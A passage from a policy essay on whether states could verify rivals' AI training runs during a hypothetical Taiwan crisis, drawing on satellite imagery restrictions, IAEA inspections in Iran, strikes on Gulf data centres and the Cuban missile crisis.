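This conflicts with MAIM, which requires the sites to stay vulnerable so that rivals can threaten them. A government that follows Frelinger and Mueller would protect its AI industry, and a believer in MAIM might see that as preparation for a bid for dominance. The conflict would be sharpest during construction, when a rival could see that a site would soon be much harder to disable. Preparing defences also takes time, so Rideout offers little to a president who first hears of it on day four of a crisis. If superintelligence did bring overwhelming military power within weeks, even defences built beforehand might not be enough.

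Mueller is one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, so his two papers don't provide independent support for this approach. The approach still has one strong advantage in principle, because it depends less than the others on knowing what a rival is training, although defenders would need to know what sort of attacks to prepare for.

### How much evidence does each position require?

| Position | What would justify an attack | Could a government know this in a crisis? |
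|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A project that threatens to bring dominance, as distinct from an ordinary AI service | It could see the site, but would need spies or inspectors to learn the purpose |
| Abecassis | Signs well before AI research runs itself | More easily, though many ordinary projects would show the same signs |
| AI Frontiers | Several kinds of indicator, judged against clear thresholds | Only if it had set the thresholds and started collecting the data beforehand |
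| CNAS | Left for government agencies to work out | Unclear until they do |
| Frelinger and Mueller | The strategy relies on resilience instead | It would need to know less about particular training runs |
| Hartung | More than a prediction of how a site might be used | Rarely, because a training run is mostly evidence about the future |

None of these sources gives a number, and no single number would suit every kind of attack a government might consider. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence but disagree about whether it is sufficient because they have different attacks in mind. In the Taiwan crisis, one adviser could say truthfully that the heat from Inner Mongolia falls far short of justifying a missile strike, and another could reply that it is enough to justify minor covert sabotage. If the president agreed with both, the sabotage order would go to the hackers who had broken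 in to find out whether the campus was dangerous, and they would have to carry it out before they knew.

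## Would the monitoring keep working as a crisis worsened?

Suppose China has let American inspectors into the Inner Mongolia campus. By the tenth day of the Taiwan crisis, they have attached a power meter to its grid connection that sends readings to both governments. American hackers still have their program inside the company's computers. On the eleventh day, a Chinese coastguard ship collides with an American destroyer, and nine sailors die. The president wants information about the campus more than ever, but each government now has new reasons to cut off the other's sources.

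### Satellites in a worsening crisis

American spy satellites would probably keep working longest, since they don't need China's permission to pass over the campus. But China can dazzle their cameras with lasers on the ground and drown out radar satellites' echoes with jammers. In January 2007 it destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, which showed that it could do the same to another country's.

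The satellites that photograph the campus also photograph ports and missile bases. If China dazzled a satellite with a laser to hide the movements of its fleet, the Americans would lose sight of the campus too, and some of them might conclude that China had done it to hide the campus.

A satellite that still works may be assigned to other targets. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article about satellite images in wartime, reports that in October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution. If military targets took priority after the collision, imaging passes over the campus might drop from one a day to one every three days. If cloud spoils half of all passes, this would raise the chance of getting no clear picture in a three-day period from about 13% to 50%.

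### Who can still buy a picture?

Allies, journalists and research groups such as Epoch AI depend on companies for satellite images. They lost access to many of these images during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the world's land every day. On 6 March it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and the area to include all of Iran.

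Planet said at the time that no government had ordered this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April it stopped releasing the images indefinitely and told customers that the US government had asked all imagery companies to do so. American law lets the government order satellite companies to withhold images, but CJR notes that the government has never formally used this power. The companies still have reason to comply with a request, because the government is their largest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that by late November Planet had only partly restored access.

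An ally can also lose access to images over a political dispute. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that Washington had bought. CJR links this to President Trump's decision to pause intelligence and aid to Ukraine.

European governments have restricted images too. According to the blog Malagis (2026), a US request of 26 May led the European Union in July to delay its free satellite data on part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found similar delays over Gaza, Israel and other areas from late March. The European Commission confirmed in November that it restricts some images, but did not say where.

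A one-day delay hardly matters for watching a building. A 14-day delay would extend the observer's nine-day timetable to 23 days, leaving six days of a 29-day training run. In 2026 the restricted zone included all of Iran, and a zone drawn the same way in a war over Taiwan would include all of China. If the White House then announced that the Inner Mongolia campus was building a weapon, few people outside government could check. They would still have the free European images, but the pixels in those are 10 metres across at best, far too coarse for counting cooling fans.

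Chinese companies kept publishing satellite images. According to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites*, the company MizarVision bought commercial images, some from Western providers, used AI to label American aircraft, fuel depots and radars in them, and posted the results on Weibo and X. On 8 May, the United States sanctioned two other Chinese companies and MizarVision, which put the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other sellers quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped showing. In a crisis over Taiwan, the public might see labelled images of the Texas campus but none of the Inner Mongolia campus.

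### What happened to the inspectors in Iran

The IAEA had inspectors in Iran when Israel began bombing nuclear sites there on 13 June 2025. They moved to a United Nations compound in Tehran and left the country after the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The bombing had already cut off the inspectors' access when the Iranian parliament voted on 25 June to bar it by law, suspending cooperation with the agency.

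In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed to resume inspections, despite the parliament's decision (UN News, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. In a letter of 2 February 2026, quoted by PBS, Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks. The second war began that month. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to any other facility, according to the agency's November report, as described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

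The agency has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is and what has happened to it. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which could be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It doesn't know where that uranium is now, or the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

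On 15 November 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged nuclear sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) adds that he suspected the International Atomic Energy Agency of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked. In September, Britain had said in a joint statement that there was no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out (UK government, 2026). The dispute is about politics and trust, which could also keep inspectors out of an undamaged data centre.

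Some monitoring continued. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. It was presumably relying on satellite images. Similar images of a damaged data centre could show whether the owner was repairing the roof, but not where the owner had moved the model.

### How long a gap could an AI agreement survive?

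If inspectors return to Iran and find all the uranium, they can resolve much of the uncertainty by weighing it, but chips keep no comparable trace of the computations they have run.

If an agreement limits the size of training runs, negotiators can calculate how long a gap in monitoring could last before it might hide a violation:

longest safe gap = permitted compute ÷ the site's speed

If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the Inner Mongolia campus would reach it in about 2.9 days. The Abilene campus, with the capacity Epoch AI estimates for November 2026, would reach it in less than seven hours. Post-training can be much quicker. The 147,000 chip-hours estimated earlier for DeepSeek's R1 would take 100,000 chips about an hour and a half, if they could share the work without losing efficiency.

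### Sensors in a burning building

The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show what war could do to a sensor on site. Drones hit the first one in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the early status messages from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. AWS said "objects" had struck the building and caused a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power, including the generators. It first expected to restore connections in several hours, then changed its estimate to at least a day.

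AWS confirmed that the objects that hit its facilities were drones almost 36 hours after first reporting a disruption, according to the trade publication The Stack. By May it expected repairs to take months. In September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

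A power meter in that first building would have lost power from both the mains and the backup generators. The firefighting water that damaged Amazon's equipment might have ruined the meter too. If its records had been stored only in that building, they might have disappeared along with the customers' data.

AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres in separate places, so that one zone can take over from another after an accident such as a fire or power cut. But the attacks disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans. The third zone kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the damaged zones. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline, though most customers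 had moved their work elsewhere by then.

### Hackers and informants

China's security services would search harder for intruders after the collision. The company could also disconnect its training computers from the internet, which would cut off the American program even if no one had found it. And if the president ordered the hackers to sabotage the campus, they would probably destroy or expose their source of information.

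Informants face similar dangers. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, had given American and British intelligence details of the type of missile that Moscow later sent to Cuba. The KGB arrested him during the crisis, on 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy announced that the missiles were there. On 2 November someone used the emergency signals he had arranged with the CIA, and the KGB detained the American who went to collect the message.

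A government can cut off everyone's communications, which silences even the informants it hasn't identified. Iran imposed a near-total blackout in early 2026, after an uprising. CJR also reports that Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress pictures of drone attacks. An engineer in Inner Mongolia might have decisive information about the campus but no safe way to send it.

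### Layers that fail together

Baker and colleagues describe their six verification methods as largely independent, but a crisis could still disable more than one at once. Several need the rival's permission, and several need electricity or a network connection in the rival's country.

| Source | Needs the rival's permission? | Needs power or a network in the rival's country? |
|---|---|---|
| Government satellites | No | No |
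| Commercial images | No, but the seller or its own government can withhold them | No |
| Sensors at the site | Yes | Yes, unless they have batteries and can store data |
| Inspectors and interviews | Yes | Only to report quickly |
| Cyber access | No | Yes |
| Informants | No | Usually |

Suppose each of the six methods has a 30% chance of failing during a crisis. If the failures were independent, all six would fail in about one crisis in 1,400. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that Beijing ends all cooperation, which would disable every method except national intelligence, and a separate 30% chance that intelligence fails. All six would then fail in at least 9% of crises, or about one in 11. Adding a seventh method that also needed Beijing's permission would hardly change that figure.

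### What does a silent sensor mean?

On the twelfth day, the meter at the Inner Mongolia campus stops reporting. American officials can think of several explanations:

- The grid has failed, or somebody has cut a cable.
- The campus is training a dangerous model, and the operator has disconnected the meter to hide it.
- The campus is doing secret military work that has nothing to do with training.
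- Chinese officials fear that the meter will help American bombers.
- A third country, or a criminal group, has attacked the site.
- Another American agency has sabotaged it without telling the analysts.

A silent meter is weaker evidence of cheating in wartime than in peacetime. Assume again that 5% of crises involve a real threat, and that a rival with something to hide would disconnect its meter half the time. If innocent sites go silent only 1% of the time, silence raises the probability of a threat from 5% to 72%. But if fighting, power cuts and cyberattacks silence 20% of innocent sites, the probability rises to only 12%. Officials who still interpreted silence as they had in peacetime would overestimate the danger sixfold and, using the earlier 50% threshold, wrongly conclude that they should attack.

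A communications attack can cut off data from sensors at sites that are working normally. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept running.

The American air force had a more dangerous experience on 24 November 1961, when its bomber headquarters suddenly lost contact with both the North American air defence command and the radar base at Thule, Greenland, which was meant to detect Soviet missiles. A Soviet attack might have begun this way, so bomber crews prepared to take off. The cause was a fault at a single telephone relay station in Colorado, which all the lines ran through even though they were supposed to be separate. A bomber circling near Thule helped rule out an attack by confirming that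 the base was still there.

The air force kept bombers near Thule partly to check whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In January 1968 one of them crashed a few kilometres from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that if it had hit the base, it could itself have caused a false alarm, because the sudden silence could have looked like a Soviet attack.

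In the Taiwan crisis, the silent meter could start a similar chain of events. Washington sends reconnaissance aircraft closer to China and tells its hackers to search more of the company's computers. Chinese officials detect both. They know that the meter failed because of a power cut, so they see no innocent reason for the American activity. They move air defences to the campus, which makes it look more important to American analysts.

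An agreement could make this worse if it treated missing information as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues mention that the parties could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is sensible when outages are rare, but during a war it could lead to a state being accused of cheating because of a power cut. Libnanews draws a better distinction in Iran's case. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted its uranium, but Libnanews treats this as a failure of monitoring, not as proof of diversion.

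### Designing sensors for a bad week

A better meter would help analysts tell these explanations apart. It could send a signed message every minute containing a serial number, the time, its battery level, whether anyone had opened its case, and a hash of its latest readings. If message 4,812 arrived and message 4,813 did not, both governments would know to the minute when contact had stopped. Many household electricity meters already use stored energy to send a "last gasp" message when their power fails. If the monitoring meter did the same, analysts could distinguish a power cut from a cut cable.

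The meter would also need its own battery and memory, so it could keep recording while nobody could reach it. A thousand readings a second, at two bytes each, add up to about 5 gigabytes a month, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Each new entry would include a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry later would break the chain from that point on and reveal the tampering. Once the connection returned, the Americans could check the missing days.

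Some evidence should come from instruments that share no cable or power supply with the meter. Satellites can measure the data center's heat and photograph the lights of nearby towns, which together help narrow down why the meter has stopped reporting.

| What other sources show | Likely reason for the meter's silence |
|---|---|
| Halls warm, local internet working | A broken meter, or someone disconnected it |
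| Halls warm, local internet down | A network failure, which would also be good cover for cheating |
| Halls cold, nearby towns dark | A power cut |
| Halls cold, damage to the roof | An attack by someone |
| Halls cold, towns lit, no visible damage | A shutdown, a local fault or sabotage |

The IAEA has long used some of this equipment, including cameras that sign their recordings and electronic seals that log each opening. In February 2021, Iran stopped handing over recordings from the agency's cameras but agreed to store them. That June, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. One of the agency's four cameras there was destroyed, and its storage device went missing. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, an idea the IAEA rejected. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras elsewhere.

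A tamper-evident record doesn't help if its owner withholds it or it is destroyed in a fire. The meter should therefore send its hashes abroad continuously. Both sides should also keep encrypted copies of the full readings in other places, because hashes alone can't restore a lost record.

For AI data centres, monitoring that could withstand a crisis is still mostly at the design stage. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether meters can detect training, not whether they would survive a blackout or an air raid. There seems to be no published trial in which researchers cut the power and network at a monitored AI data centre to see what both sides would conclude.

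Such a trial could also test rules for outages. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP at the Inner Mongolia campus, the rules might be:

1. The operator reports an outage within an hour and gives the cause, if known.
2. A joint repair team reaches the site within a day.
3. If the meter is still silent after two days, the operator switches off the chips.
4. Satellites confirm that the halls have cooled.

The third step keeps the gap below the 2.9 days the campus would need to reach the limit. It also gives the operator a reason to repair the meter, because at $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. But it would also let a saboteur shut down the whole campus by breaking one meter and delaying the repair team. At Abilene, where the safe gap is under seven hours, a repair team that took a day to arrive would be too late.

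### Would the monitoring help an attacker?

Chinese officials might disconnect the meter because they fear it will guide American missiles, although the campus's location is hardly secret. A data centre can't move, so even a two-week-old image would show a missile planner where to aim. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay is enough to stop enemies from using images for targeting, but this is plausible only for targets that move, such as aircraft and troops.

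Evidence from the Iran war about the danger of published images is mixed. CJR wrote in May that there was no evidence of Iran using images from American companies. IBTimes UK cites an assessment by American military intelligence that Iran was using MizarVision's labelled images to plan strikes. Both can be true only if the images Iran used weren't from American companies, or if they were and reached Iran through MizarVision untraced.

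Iran also needed very little detail to target data centres. Mreža's *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of American technology companies, among them Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The Guards said the strikes were meant to establish what role the sites played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, so by their account uncertainty about the sites' purpose was a reason to attack.

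A monitoring system could give an attacker more useful information than an address. It might show which hall was training the model, which substation served it and when the operator sent out a backup. After an attack, a live meter would show whether the power had gone off, which would help the attacker decide whether to strike again. Gharibabadi's suspicion of the inspectors is about the same kind of information.

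Under the threshold rule, that information could make an attack worthwhile on weaker evidence. For a government that would lose 20 units by attacking to prevent a loss of 100, raising the attack's chance of success from 50% to 80% lowers the threshold from 40% to 25%. A single alarm from the less accurate monitoring system, which implied a 32% probability, would then justify an attack.

Engineers can reduce the risk by making the meter report less. It could sit where the power line enters the campus and send only a signed "no training detected" message, while the detailed readings stayed encrypted unless both governments agreed to open them. The regular status messages would still show whether the meter was working, though a battery would keep them going after the halls had lost power. Analysts would have less information when judging an alarm.

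The owner can also protect the site itself. After the Iranian attacks, the UAE began revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project. The options include spreading the facilities out and putting some underground, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. If China did the same in Inner Mongolia, the chips would be harder to destroy, and American analysts would have fewer cooling units to count from above.

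## How far does the comparison with tracking military forces hold?

The American officials trying to interpret the silent meter also get daily reports on Chinese ships, aircraft and missile units. Intelligence agencies have decades of experience tracking military forces, and writers on AI deterrence often draw on it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, use a diagram to present MAIM and nuclear deterrence as parallel. If a training run resembles a missile deployment, the president can treat reports on the two alike. Otherwise, the familiar style of briefing could make the evidence about the campus seem stronger than it is.

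### How analysts watch for an attack

Intelligence agencies keep lists of the steps a rival would probably take before going to war. Analysts call each step an indicator, and they call evidence that the rival has taken it an indication. For an invasion of Taiwan, the list might include landing ships gathering in ports opposite the island, hospitals stocking blood, commanders cancelling leave, mobile missiles leaving their garrisons and submarines putting to sea. A rival could have an innocent reason for any one of these, so analysts judge them together and estimate the probability of war.

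They also need years of peacetime observation for comparison. Suppose a navy usually has two of its six missile submarines at sea, and regular counts have found five out in only one week in 500. If the navy would send out five before 80% of attacks, then seeing five empty berths raises the estimated chance of an attack from 5% to about 95%. Suppose a dangerous AI project would also have an 80% chance of keeping every hall on a data center campus warm, but every hall is warm in four ordinary weeks out of ten. Finding them all warm then raises the estimated chance of such a project from 5% to only about 10%.

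Satellites can't photograph everything that matters. A picture of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside, so negotiators have agreed on counting rules. Under SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, if either side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The START treaty of 1991 let each side ask the other to open the roofs of its mobile-launcher garages, so that the launchers inside could be counted from satellite images.

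A similar rule for AI could treat every large campus as if it were used only for training. The Inner Mongolia campus would then use up 10²⁶ FLOP of China's allowance every 29 days, even if it were used only to answer customers' questions. States could accept such overcounting for missiles because missiles have no other use, but few would accept it for a campus that earns money. The rule would also go out of date as training methods improved, whereas a missile counted as ten warheads in 1991 was no more powerful ten years later.

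### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-known success of this kind of monitoring, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba, followed a mistaken forecast. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not risk putting nuclear weapons there, according to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history by the American agency that analyses satellite images. Missile equipment had reached the area around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, a day or two earlier.

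No American aircraft photographed it for almost a month. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, traces the delay to a White House meeting on 10 September. Officials feared that Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles would shoot down a U-2 spy plane, so they replaced one long flight over the island with two that stayed offshore and two that crossed only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Bad weather then delayed the flights further, because the CIA cancelled a flight when more than 25% cloud was forecast.

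After that, events moved quickly:

- 14 October: A U-2 photographs the San Cristóbal area, where informants and intercepted signals had pointed to missile activity.
- 15 October: Eight cans of film reach the photo interpreters shortly before 10 a.m. They identify medium-range missiles that day.
- 16 October: President Kennedy hears the news in the morning.
- 22 October: Kennedy tells the public and announces a naval blockade, which he calls a quarantine.
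- 25 October: The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, shows the photographs to the UN Security Council.
- 27 October: Intelligence reports say that five missile sites are operational. A Soviet anti-aircraft missile shoots down a U-2 and kills its pilot.
- 28 October: Khrushchev announces that the Soviet Union will dismantle the missiles and take them home.
- Early November: Soviet ships carry the missiles away, and their crews uncover them so that Americans can photograph them.
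- 20 November: Kennedy lifts the quarantine after Moscow agrees to remove its Il-28 bombers as well.
- 7 December: The US Navy reports that it has seen and photographed 42 bomber fuselages on three Soviet ships.

The photographs were decisive largely because the interpreters could compare them with material they already had. This included U-2 pictures from 29 August, two of which appear in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* and show no construction at San Cristóbal or at Guanajay. The interpreters also had Soviet weapons manuals from the spy Oleg Penkovsky and albums of pictures that Western attachés had taken at Moscow parades. The manuals and albums let them match shapes and measurements to a known missile that could reach American cities. A medium-range missile also has no civilian use that anyone at the UN could plausibly have claimed for it.

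Analysts studying the Inner Mongolia campus also have earlier pictures, and they can match its cooling units to product catalogues to estimate how many chips it holds. But they have no manual for an unreleased model. Chinese companies do publish some of their models, much as a military displays weapons at a parade, but the president is worried about one they haven't published.

### Counting what left Cuba

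The withdrawal was harder to verify than the deployment. Fidel Castro would not let inspectors in, and the UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, returned from Havana with "assurances" but no inspection rights, according to the Navy Department Library's *Abeyance and Negotiation*. The State Department's *Telegram 1200 to USUN, November 5* lists the substitutes Moscow offered, including photographs of the dismantled sites, shipping schedules and permission for American vessels to come alongside Soviet ships.

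The Soviet Union declared 42 bombers on three ships, 12 on one and 15 on each of the others. Counting them on the ships worked as a check on their removal because an aircraft on a ship can't also be in Cuba. According to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, the crew of the last ship to be inspected took the ends off nine crates to show what was in them. Aerial photographs of Cuba from 5 and 6 December then showed no remaining offensive weapons of the types Kennedy had named.

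The Americans never verified the warheads in the same way. Their negotiators insisted that checking the warheads was no more "pointless" than checking the rockets, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*. In mid-November, the United States ordered a secret aerial inspection with a neutron sensor to look for nuclear cargo on ships thought to be heading for Cuba. Soviet sources later indicated that about 160 warheads had reached the island. American intelligence had not confirmed any of them during the crisis.

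So even in this unusually successful case, outsiders could count the large objects but not the small ones that made them so dangerous. This gap mattered less than it would with AI, because a warhead needs a missile or an aircraft to carry it, and the Americans could watch those leave. Model weights can run on any suitable chips, which exist in many countries.

This table compares the monitoring of military forces and AI training, with nuclear programmes in between.

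| | Missiles, ships and troops | Nuclear programmes | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding them | Easy for silos and bases, hard for mobile forces | Easy for large plants, hard for small or buried ones | Easy for large campuses, hard for small sites |
| Civilian use | Little | Electricity, medicine and research | Much of the work at most sites |
| Signs of imminent danger | Fuelling, dispersal, cancelled leave | Higher enrichment, missing material | None that outsiders can rely on |
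| Agreed units | Launchers and warheads | Kilograms of uranium or plutonium | None; FLOP comes closest |
| Usual owner | The state | The state or a regulated company | A private company |
| Can the owner copy the dangerous part? | No | The designs, but not the material | Yes, as a file |
| Left after a successful attack | Other weapons | Knowledge and perhaps hidden material | Knowledge and perhaps the model |

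### Where a data centre is easier to watch

A large data centre takes far longer to build than a missile base did in 1962. San Cristóbal had no missile sites on 29 August, but 59 days later it had four, three of them operational. The first building at Abilene took almost 16 months. It also needed a grid connection and a great deal of cooling equipment, all visible from above. The owner of a data centre can't move it under cover when a satellite is due, as they could a mobile missile launcher.

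Analysts can learn to recognise both military sites and data centres by their layout. Photo interpreters recognised finished Soviet anti-aircraft sites by their Star of David pattern, and the National Security Archive has a picture of one. Analysts looking for data centres use rows of chillers and generators in much the same way.

This advantage applies only to the building. A four-week gap in photographs, like the one in 1962, would hardly affect an estimate of when a campus will open, but it would hide almost all of a 29-day training run at a campus that was already open.

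### Full power can be an ordinary day

Armed forces can't stay at their highest readiness for long, because crews get tired and machines need repair. The number of American aircraft ready to carry out the nuclear war plan rose from 844 on 23 October 1962 to 1,613 on 14 November. A few days later, commanders of the forces standing by to attack Cuba reported that they could hold their current readiness for about 30 more days without harm, according to the Navy Department Library. A rival that sees a whole fleet at sea can therefore infer that something unusual is going on.

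A data-centre company loses money on idle chips, so it would like to keep them all busy year-round. A government that wanted to hide a change in activity could also run meaningless calculations whenever there was no real work. The electricity for the computers would cost at most about $210,000 a day for a campus with 174 megawatts of IT power, assuming a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Modern War Institute describes how both armies in Ukraine build decoys that imitate the heat and radar signature of real weapons. A data centre wouldn't need a decoy, because its chips give off the same heat whatever they calculate.

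A military stand-down is also easier to see and slower to reverse than a pause in AI training. After the agreement on the bombers, the US military lengthened its preparation time for air strikes on Cuba from 12 hours to 72, and for an invasion from 7 days to 18. Cuban and Soviet observers could watch units go home and know that they would take time to return. A company can resume a paused training run from a checkpoint, often within hours, so a pause gives a rival much less reassurance.

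### No fuelling and no agreed line

Before Soviet crews in Cuba could fire a missile, they had to raise it, fill it with liquid fuel and fit a warhead, which took hours and was partly visible from the air. A training run has no such stage. Its last day looks the same from outside as earlier days, and when it ends, the data halls may cool down or the next job may start immediately. An army that has finished its preparations can also go quiet, which is why the final days before an attack sometimes bring fewer warnings than the weeks before. Observers can still photograph the army, but they can't photograph a finished model because it is a file.

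A missile's performance is also fairly predictable. Test flights establish its range, and every missile of the same type will fly about as far. But even the developer of a new AI model doesn't know what the model can do until someone has tested it.

AI development also has no event that everyone would recognise as the start of danger. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute thinks nothing similar will reveal the first superintelligent system, and that people may come to accept its existence only gradually. Some senior Americans doubted the Soviet bomb despite the filter samples, so disputed benchmark scores would probably convince fewer people.

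A vague line can lead to panic as well as complacency. Governments might treat a new model as a weapon the day it finished training, although electricity and the internet took years or decades to change economies and armies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that engineering, production and training lie between any new military idea and its use. If he is right, a rival that missed the end of a training run would still have time to notice new weapons being tested or factories being converted. The main exception is a model that finds flaws in software, since its owner could use it almost at once.

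Private ownership also makes the signals harder to read. A rival can assume that a government ordered its bombers to go on alert, but a company may fill its data centre because a product is selling well, or postpone a release because of a lawsuit. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do to attract investors, and that the American government has a relatively small voice compared with theirs. Chinese analysts who read a company's claims about transforming warfare would have to judge whether the claims were useful military intelligence or advertising.

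### What does an attack remove?

Destroying a data centre removes less of the threat than destroying a missile does. The attack destroys the chips, but a copy of the model may already be elsewhere, and the engineers who trained it would still know how to train another.

The same difference affects a negotiated withdrawal. Khrushchev could show 42 bombers leaving Cuba, which matched the number Moscow had declared, and the Americans found none left behind. China could prove that it had a new model by handing over 42 hard drives, each with a copy, but American officials couldn't tell whether it had kept a 43rd.

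A rival may also prefer to leave the project alone. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what research they could and then put it to better use. A government with that plan would want the American data centres to keep running, but would have no such reason to protect American missiles.

### Would anything strike back?

On 21 October 1962, Kennedy's military advisers told him that an air strike could destroy at best 90% of the known missiles in Cuba. The remaining missiles might have destroyed American cities, which was a strong argument against attacking. A country can't retaliate with what is left of a damaged AI project, so it would have to use its other forces. The attacker may doubt that a government would risk nuclear war over chips. If the attack was secret sabotage, the victim may not know whom to punish.

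Hendrycks and colleagues suggest understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences against each other's missiles. The parallel is limited because the treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate, which made attacking first less attractive, whereas an agreement to leave data centres exposed would preserve each side's ability to attack them first.

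AI projects are less dangerous than missiles in one respect. A government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack may be tempted to fire them while it can. A government that expects to lose a half-trained model has no such option, and is more likely to hurry the training, skip safety tests or send copies to other sites. These reactions are worrying, but they leave the other side time to respond.

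The rival's nuclear forces also limit what the winner of an AI race could do. Fearon expects these forces to survive the arrival of AGI, because nobody could rehearse a perfect first strike in realistic conditions and the defender would have many countermeasures. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, reach a similar conclusion in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Under the threshold rule, a state with a secure nuclear force would lose less from a rival's model, so an attack on the data centre is harder to justify.

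This reassurance depends on the missiles staying hidden. Winter-Levy warns that if AI helped a state find more in the intelligence it already collects, its rivals might not notice. They could see new sensors across an ocean but not better software for reading old data. Chinese officials might fear the Texas campus for this reason, and satellite pictures of it could not show whether they were right.

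### Are military forces really so easy to read?

The comparison so far makes military intelligence look more capable than it is. Analysts often struggle to find forces and to understand what they are doing. During the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, when there were about 42,000. The US Navy also lost track of a merchant ship of interest, the *Theodor Korner*, after it left the Baltic on 30 October, and didn't establish its position until 17 November.

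Mobile missiles are harder to find than most data centres. Lalwani explains that crews hide launchers under netting or bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. A launcher that can drive 50 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres after one hour, and about 71,000 after three. Keeping to roads makes the real area smaller, but doubling the speed still roughly quadruples it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than 1,000 missions against Iraq's Scud missiles, and a later study for the US Air Force couldn't confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers.

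Submarines are even harder to track because seawater blocks radar, the sea is full of other noises, and modern submarines are very quiet. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently without either crew detecting the other beforehand. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only about a 60% chance of destroying them all.

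However, hidden submarines can make both sides feel safer. Each government knows roughly how many the other has, because it can count them under construction and in port, and neither can hope to destroy them all. A hidden training site leaves the rival unsure whether a project even exists, which is much closer to the uncertainty that led to the invasion of Iraq.

Military equipment can also have more than one purpose. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a photograph of one leaving its garrison doesn't show what sort of war its crew is preparing for. Dispersal is ambiguous too, since a government that fears an attack will send its submarines to sea for safety. If frightened but peaceful governments do this in 20% of crises, the five empty berths that implied a 95% chance of attack in normal times would imply only about 17%.

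Analysts have made this kind of mistake in both directions. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, American analysts saw the military preparations but thought war unlikely, partly because Egypt had held similar exercises before. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes an official review that called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

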